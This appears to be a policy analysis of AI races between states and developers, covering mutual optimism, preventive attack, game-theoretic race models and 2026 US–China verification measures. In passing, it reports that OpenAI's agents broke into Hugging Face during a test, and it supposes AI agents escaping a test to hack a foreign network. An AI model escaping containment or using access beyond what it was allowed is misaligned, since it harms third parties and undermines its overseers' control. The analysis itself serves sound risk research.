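A mistake about who is ahead can amount to mutual optimism only if both states think they are ahead and each believes that its lead in AI would help it win a war. A state can lead in research without being ready to fight. Confidence about the research may even postpone a war. Katzke and Futerman argue that China might hold off from attacking an American superintelligence project if it thought it was likely enough to win the race itself. If both governments expected to win, both would prefer to wait, and the danger would come when one discovered that it was losing.

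When both states think they are behind, a settlement is easy to find because neither expects much from war. But both have reason to spend more and take more risks to catch up, as the United States did during the missile gap. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites earlier work showing that a competitor that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which raises the risk of disaster.

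Disagreement about the future can be dangerous even if the two sides agree about the present. Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a war today, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so B expects 0.4 from fighting now. B believes that A's AI will soon give A a 0.9 chance of winning. War would then be worth nothing to B, and A could demand the whole stake. A expects its chance to rise only to 0.6, which would leave B with a war payoff of 0.3, so A sees no need to reassure B. Showing B its research might calm B if A's forecast is right, but would confirm B's fears if B's forecast is right.

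In the second case, B needs a promise it can trust. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that no other country could then hold it to its earlier commitments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not use such an advantage to trample them. It suggests that merely making them more confident of this might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. It also notes that writers on the subject disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

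In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider the probability of a preventive attack "low in absolute terms". They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. Optimism could contribute to such a war. If the weaker state accepted that it would lose, it might give up its AI project to avoid being attacked. It would be more likely to refuse if it doubted the stronger state's advantage or did not trust the stronger state to leave it alone afterwards.

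### Cheap attacks and nuclear war

Suppose two governments are in dispute over a stake worth 1, and each thinks it is ahead and puts its chance of winning a war at 0.6. If fighting would cost each of them 0.05, each expects 0.55 from war. Together they would want 1.10, so no division of the stake would satisfy both. If fighting would cost each of them 0.3, each expects only 0.3, and any division that gives each at least that much would suit both. With these beliefs, mutual optimism rules out a settlement only if the combined costs are below 0.2.

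Neither side can be more than certain of victory, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can't add up to more than 2. If the combined costs of a war exceed the value of the whole stake, even complete confidence on both sides can't rule out a settlement. A war between nuclear powers could cost far more than the stake is worth.

However, leaders may expect a fight to stay limited. Suppose a limited clash would cost each side 0.05 times the value of the stake, and nuclear war would cost each ten times its value. A 1 percent risk of nuclear war adds 0.1 to each side's expected cost, which brings the combined cost to 0.3 and leaves room for a deal. If both governments put the risk at 0.2 percent, the combined cost is only 0.14 and there is no room for a deal. Two nuclear powers can therefore be mutually optimistic if they are confident enough that they can control escalation.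 A better estimate of the other side's AI would not necessarily correct that confidence.

Fearon argues that AGI is very unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm an opponent, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, using a system it could never fully test. The defender could add decoys or deliver its weapons without missiles. Fearon thinks leaders would seldom consider a first strike worth the risk, although in an intense crisis each side might fear the other was about to try one.

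In one theory, a crisis between nuclear powers is like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the stake can win even if its army is weaker. If the theory is right, estimates of resolve matter more in such a crisis than estimates of AI capability, and inspecting data centres would not reveal how much risk a government would accept.

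The nuclear argument applies less to sabotage. Mueller lists cyberattacks, assassinations and covert operations among the ways a state could hold back a rival's AI. The attacker would lose very little by trying some of these, and he notes that an attack with almost nothing to lose can be tempting even if its chance of success is minuscule. Suppose attempting sabotage would lose B 0.001 of the stake whatever the outcome, and success would be worth 0.1. The attempt is then worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 percent, so B does not have to be optimistic to try it. If the loss is 0.05, B needs a chance of at least one half, and overestimating that chance could lead it to attack.

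Optimism about AI matters more for lower-risk actions such as sabotage than for war between nuclear powers, but it matters less when an action carries almost no risk. The risk also depends on whether the victim can identify the attacker and is willing to retaliate. Mueller points out that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but that a cyberattack might remain secret. Each government might also underestimate how strongly the other would react, so an operation that seemed low-risk could start a major war.

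Fighting over Taiwan would fall in between. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack, but he expects AI to favour defenders overall because attackers have to cross open ground or water under fire. China and the United States could study the same technology and each conclude that it helped their own side.

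### Whether uncertainty provokes or restrains

Fearon also thinks that uncertainty about AI could make war slightly less likely. If both governments feared that hackers had compromised their military systems, each would be less confident that a complicated operation would work. If each had put its chance of winning at 0.6, both estimates might fall to 0.5, and a settlement would then be possible however low the costs of fighting. Rendall and colleagues expect the opposite, because a government that does not know its systems are compromised will be too confident. The outcome depends on whether leaders take account of what they do not know. Friedman's survey, in which national security officials were far too sure of their answers, gives some reason to doubt that they will.

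Uncertainty can also discourage a preventive attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also deter leaders from taking great risks while they don't know how large or near the danger is. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be especially likely if it were clear that a rival's AI was improving itself at an explosive rate.

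Better information could either prevent an attack or prompt one. Suppose that attacking A's project would cause B a loss of 0.3, and would prevent a loss of 0.6 if A was about to make a breakthrough but nothing otherwise. B would then attack only if it thought the chance of a breakthrough was above one half.

| B's initial belief that a breakthrough is close | Chance of attack without better information | Chance of attack if B learns the truth |
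|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |

If B initially doubts the danger, learning the truth makes an attack more likely, because B will then attack whenever the danger is real. If B is already alarmed enough to attack, learning the truth may reassure it. The table assumes that B's initial belief is correct on average.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises a proposal that states should deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It argues that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely ever to be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to strike. This uncertainty would make a deliberate attack hard to justify, but it would also lead each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

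Kreps suggests that AGI might eventually reduce the uncertainty. Governments could use it to simulate crises and forecast how rivals would react, and forecasts that partly agreed would give diplomats a common starting point. She recognises that such systems could also spread flawed assumptions if leaders trusted them too much. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning that military AI may absorb the biases of the states that build it. Two governments with separate systems might each receive a detailed forecast of their own victory and trust it more than they would trust a general's forecast.

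Simulations are the closest thing to evidence about an actual race. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about developing very powerful AI, in which the players who had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This fits the fear of a future shift in power better than mutual optimism, because those players knew they were losing. As in Johnson's war games, though, the players could attack without getting anyone killed.

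## Models of AI races with hidden and open progress

Two governments in a crisis either settle or fight, while two developers racing to build a powerful AI system decide how much safety to give up for speed. A race can end badly even if nobody rejects an offer or attacks, because the winner's system may cause a disaster or the winner may be a hostile rival. Researchers model such races to study whether developers take more or fewer precautions when they know how capable their rivals are.

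### A race that the highest score wins

In an early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) give each team a random capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, everyone suffers a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is therefore as bad as a disaster.

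Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows all of them. Suppose there are two teams, the enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2.

If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by 0.005. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI would be 0.01 more likely to fail. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams take full precautions.

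If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.6 expects to beat 80 percent of possible rivals and chooses a safety of 0.8. Cutting that to 0.79 would let it beat another 1 percent of rivals, a gain of 0.008, but the extra risk in the races it would have won anyway would cancel that gain. Stronger teams are more careful because they expect to win and so have more to lose if their AI fails.

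Now suppose both teams know that their capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4. With full precautions, the stronger team would win by 0.6 to 0.4. The weaker team gets nothing if it loses, so it cuts its safety to 0.7, which raises its score to 0.7 and puts it ahead. The stronger team then cuts its safety to 0.8 and scores 0.8. They continue until the weaker team has no precautions left and scores 1.4. The stronger team can match that only by cutting its safety to 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster.

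| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.9 and 0.5 | 5% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 70% | 50% |

Openness makes the first race more dangerous because the teams learn that they are close. The other two races become safer because the stronger team learns that its rival is well behind. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each also knows its rival's.

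In the first row, before either team learns about the other, one team puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and the other at 0.7, which add up to 1.5. Such estimates could make a settlement impossible in a crisis, but in this race both teams are careful because of their optimism, and correcting it quadruples the risk of disaster.

According to the paper's abstract, more information increases the danger, but the paper's formulas allow exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each also knows the other's. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the risk is about 67 percent whether or not the teams know each other's capabilities. With that many teams, the strongest usually has a close rival, and assumes it does even when it can't see the others' capabilities.

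The safest setting, in which teams do not know even their own capability, is no longer realistic. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this setting in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Today's leading developers can at least test the systems they have built.

Developers in this model also have a reason to refuse openness. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, a team with a capability of 1.9 that knows nothing about its rival expects a payoff of 0.90 if both keep their capabilities secret and 0.70 if both reveal them. It would usually win either way, but in an open race it might find a rival close behind and have to give up safety to stay ahead. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, the side making the offer was never worse off for learning its opponent's strength.

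### When the stronger side can lose

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, although research often depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but let the state with the lower score win sometimes. How often it does depends on what they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than the other's wins 55 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 77 percent at 6 and 98 percent at 20. As decisiveness increases without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

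Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness makes a race less dangerous than secrecy unless decisiveness is high. In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy at a decisiveness of 6.

Much of the danger in a secret race comes from weak states, which cut corners because they assume they are behind, whereas in an open race it comes from states that can see they are close to their rivals. If luck plays a large part, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, so they quickly restore their precautions. Weak states in a secret race respond more slowly because they still believe they need to catch up.

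In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each controls only part of the risk. This version seems closer to AI development, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Applying the result to AI requires estimating decisiveness, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is low in new fields and high when a technology improves on an existing one or is nearly finished. They warned in 2023 against hype about rapid progress, partly because many experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Several forecasts now put it much sooner, and developers are improving systems that already work. By their criterion, decisiveness has probably risen, which weakens the case for openness about capabilities.

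Their best historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Spending rose sharply, and the Americans went ahead with the first test even though some physicists still worried it might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations had shown that this was improbable, so it is debatable how much safety the Americans gave up.

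Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. This supports the idea that learning of a large lead makes people less willing to take risks. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose the war. A project may have acquired other goals by the time its rival drops out.

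Emery-Xu and colleagues also compare four cases that differ in how open the work was and how far apart the rivals were. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in public when the Americans were close behind, and the United States hurried to catch up. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them as illustrations and mostly judge risk by how fast a country built its weapons rather than by accidents or neglected precautions.

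### Making restraint visible

Both models assume that the rivals will race. Katzke and Futerman ask whether two governments would race to build superintelligence at all if each could see that the other was holding back. They call the situation a trust dilemma. Each government prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, but would rather race than let the other race alone. They use these payoffs:

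| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10 each | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, A expects a payoff of 10*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q* from racing. Restraint is better whenever *q* is above one ninth. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification can be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

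The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. That payoff is low on the assumption that even the winner would risk war, loss of control over its AI and a takeover by the few people who command it. If racing alone were worth 9, A would hold back only if it were more than 50 percent sure that B would too. If it were worth more than 10, A would race even if it could see B holding back. A government that was confident of controlling superintelligence might well value racing alone that highly.

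Another of their examples shows how suspicion can start a race. The United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers that outcome equally bad. It therefore builds one. Better evidence of Chinese restraint could lower the 20 percent to 5 percent. The United States would then do better to wait, provided it wanted superintelligence only for protection.

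For this purpose inspectors need to find out whether a superintelligence project exists, but not how well it is going. Besides satellite images of its data centres, Katzke and Futerman suggest using whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips. States could also keep the computers that train the largest models apart from those that run military AI, which would ease the conflict between verification and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But all this would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to get the same results with much less computing power. The evidence must also arrive early, because a government that discovers a rival's project a month before completion may have no time to start its own.

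Visible safety could help in the earlier race too. Suppose two teams have known capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4, as before, but the enmity is only 0.5. If they compete, the stronger team wins with a safety of 0.4, and their payoffs are 0.4 and 0.2. If both take full precautions, the payoffs are 1 and 0.5, so both would gain from agreeing to do so.

The weaker team could break the agreement by cutting its safety to just under 0.8. It would then win the race and get a payoff of almost 0.8. If the stronger team noticed in time, it would cut its safety too, and the weaker team's payoff would fall back to 0.2. So the agreement can hold if each team can observe the other's precautions. At an enmity of 1, however, the weaker team gets nothing with or without the agreement, so it has no reason to sign.

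### Learning that the race is lost

In the war models, a government that learns it is weaker can accept a worse settlement. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to model a technology race as bargaining over shares, because the winner may suddenly gain so much power. A state that learns it is losing may then have no settlement to accept.

In the race models, a large known gap is safe because the weaker side can't win by cutting corners. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a lagging state uses a risky technology before it has caught up only if it is fairly capable and the rivals are very hostile. But in the race between teams with capabilities of 1.9 and 0.5, the weaker team thinks it has a 25 percent chance of winning until it learns the gap. If the enmity is 1, it is then certain to get nothing. A government in that position could attack or sabotage its rival, which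 the race model doesn't allow. The pair with no risk of an accident may therefore have the strongest motive for a preventive attack.

The stronger side could give the weaker one a reason to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Disclosure could help the two states find out whether or not such a pact is possible.

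### What the proposals of 2026 would reveal

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI later that month. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release.

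President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

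| Measure | What it would reveal | Who would learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The abilities of unreleased models and the precautions around them | The evaluators, and anyone they report to |
| Sharing testing practices | How each side tests its models, though not necessarily the results | Both governments |
| Incident channel | Accidents that a government knows about and chooses to report | The other government |
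| Pledge of human control | Nothing, unless someone monitors it | Nobody |

The effect of embedded evaluators would depend on what they published. Reports on the capabilities of unreleased models could show companies that they were nearly level, which is the most dangerous discovery in the models of AI races. Reports on precautions would be more useful for an agreement to go slowly. Beijing might not trust evaluators who worked by arrangement with American companies. The reports would also give no equivalent view of Chinese developers unless those developers accepted evaluators too.

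Shared testing practices would help each government measure its own AI systems. In both race models, teams that learn only their own capability take no more precautions than teams that know nothing, and often fewer. But the race models leave out the main reason for testing, which is to find dangers that developers can fix. If the two governments used the same tests, they would also be less likely to draw different conclusions from the same results.

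The incident channel could also keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, Beijing might think the American government was attacking. A quick warning from Washington could make it easier for Beijing to believe that it was an accident. However, a real attacker could send the same warning, and a government cannot report an accident that its companies have not noticed, as was the case at first with the Hugging Face attack.

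The pledge to keep humans in control concerns how armed forces use AI, so neither side would learn from it who was ahead. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An inspector might see an officer approve each decision in an exercise, but would struggle to prove that the same system could not act without approval in a war.

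None of these measures would show whether either country was secretly building superintelligence, which is what the trust dilemma argument requires. Washington is also still trying to slow China down. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, it further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead and that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. If the gap in AI were that large, then according to the race models, openness about it would reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also show Beijing that it was losing.
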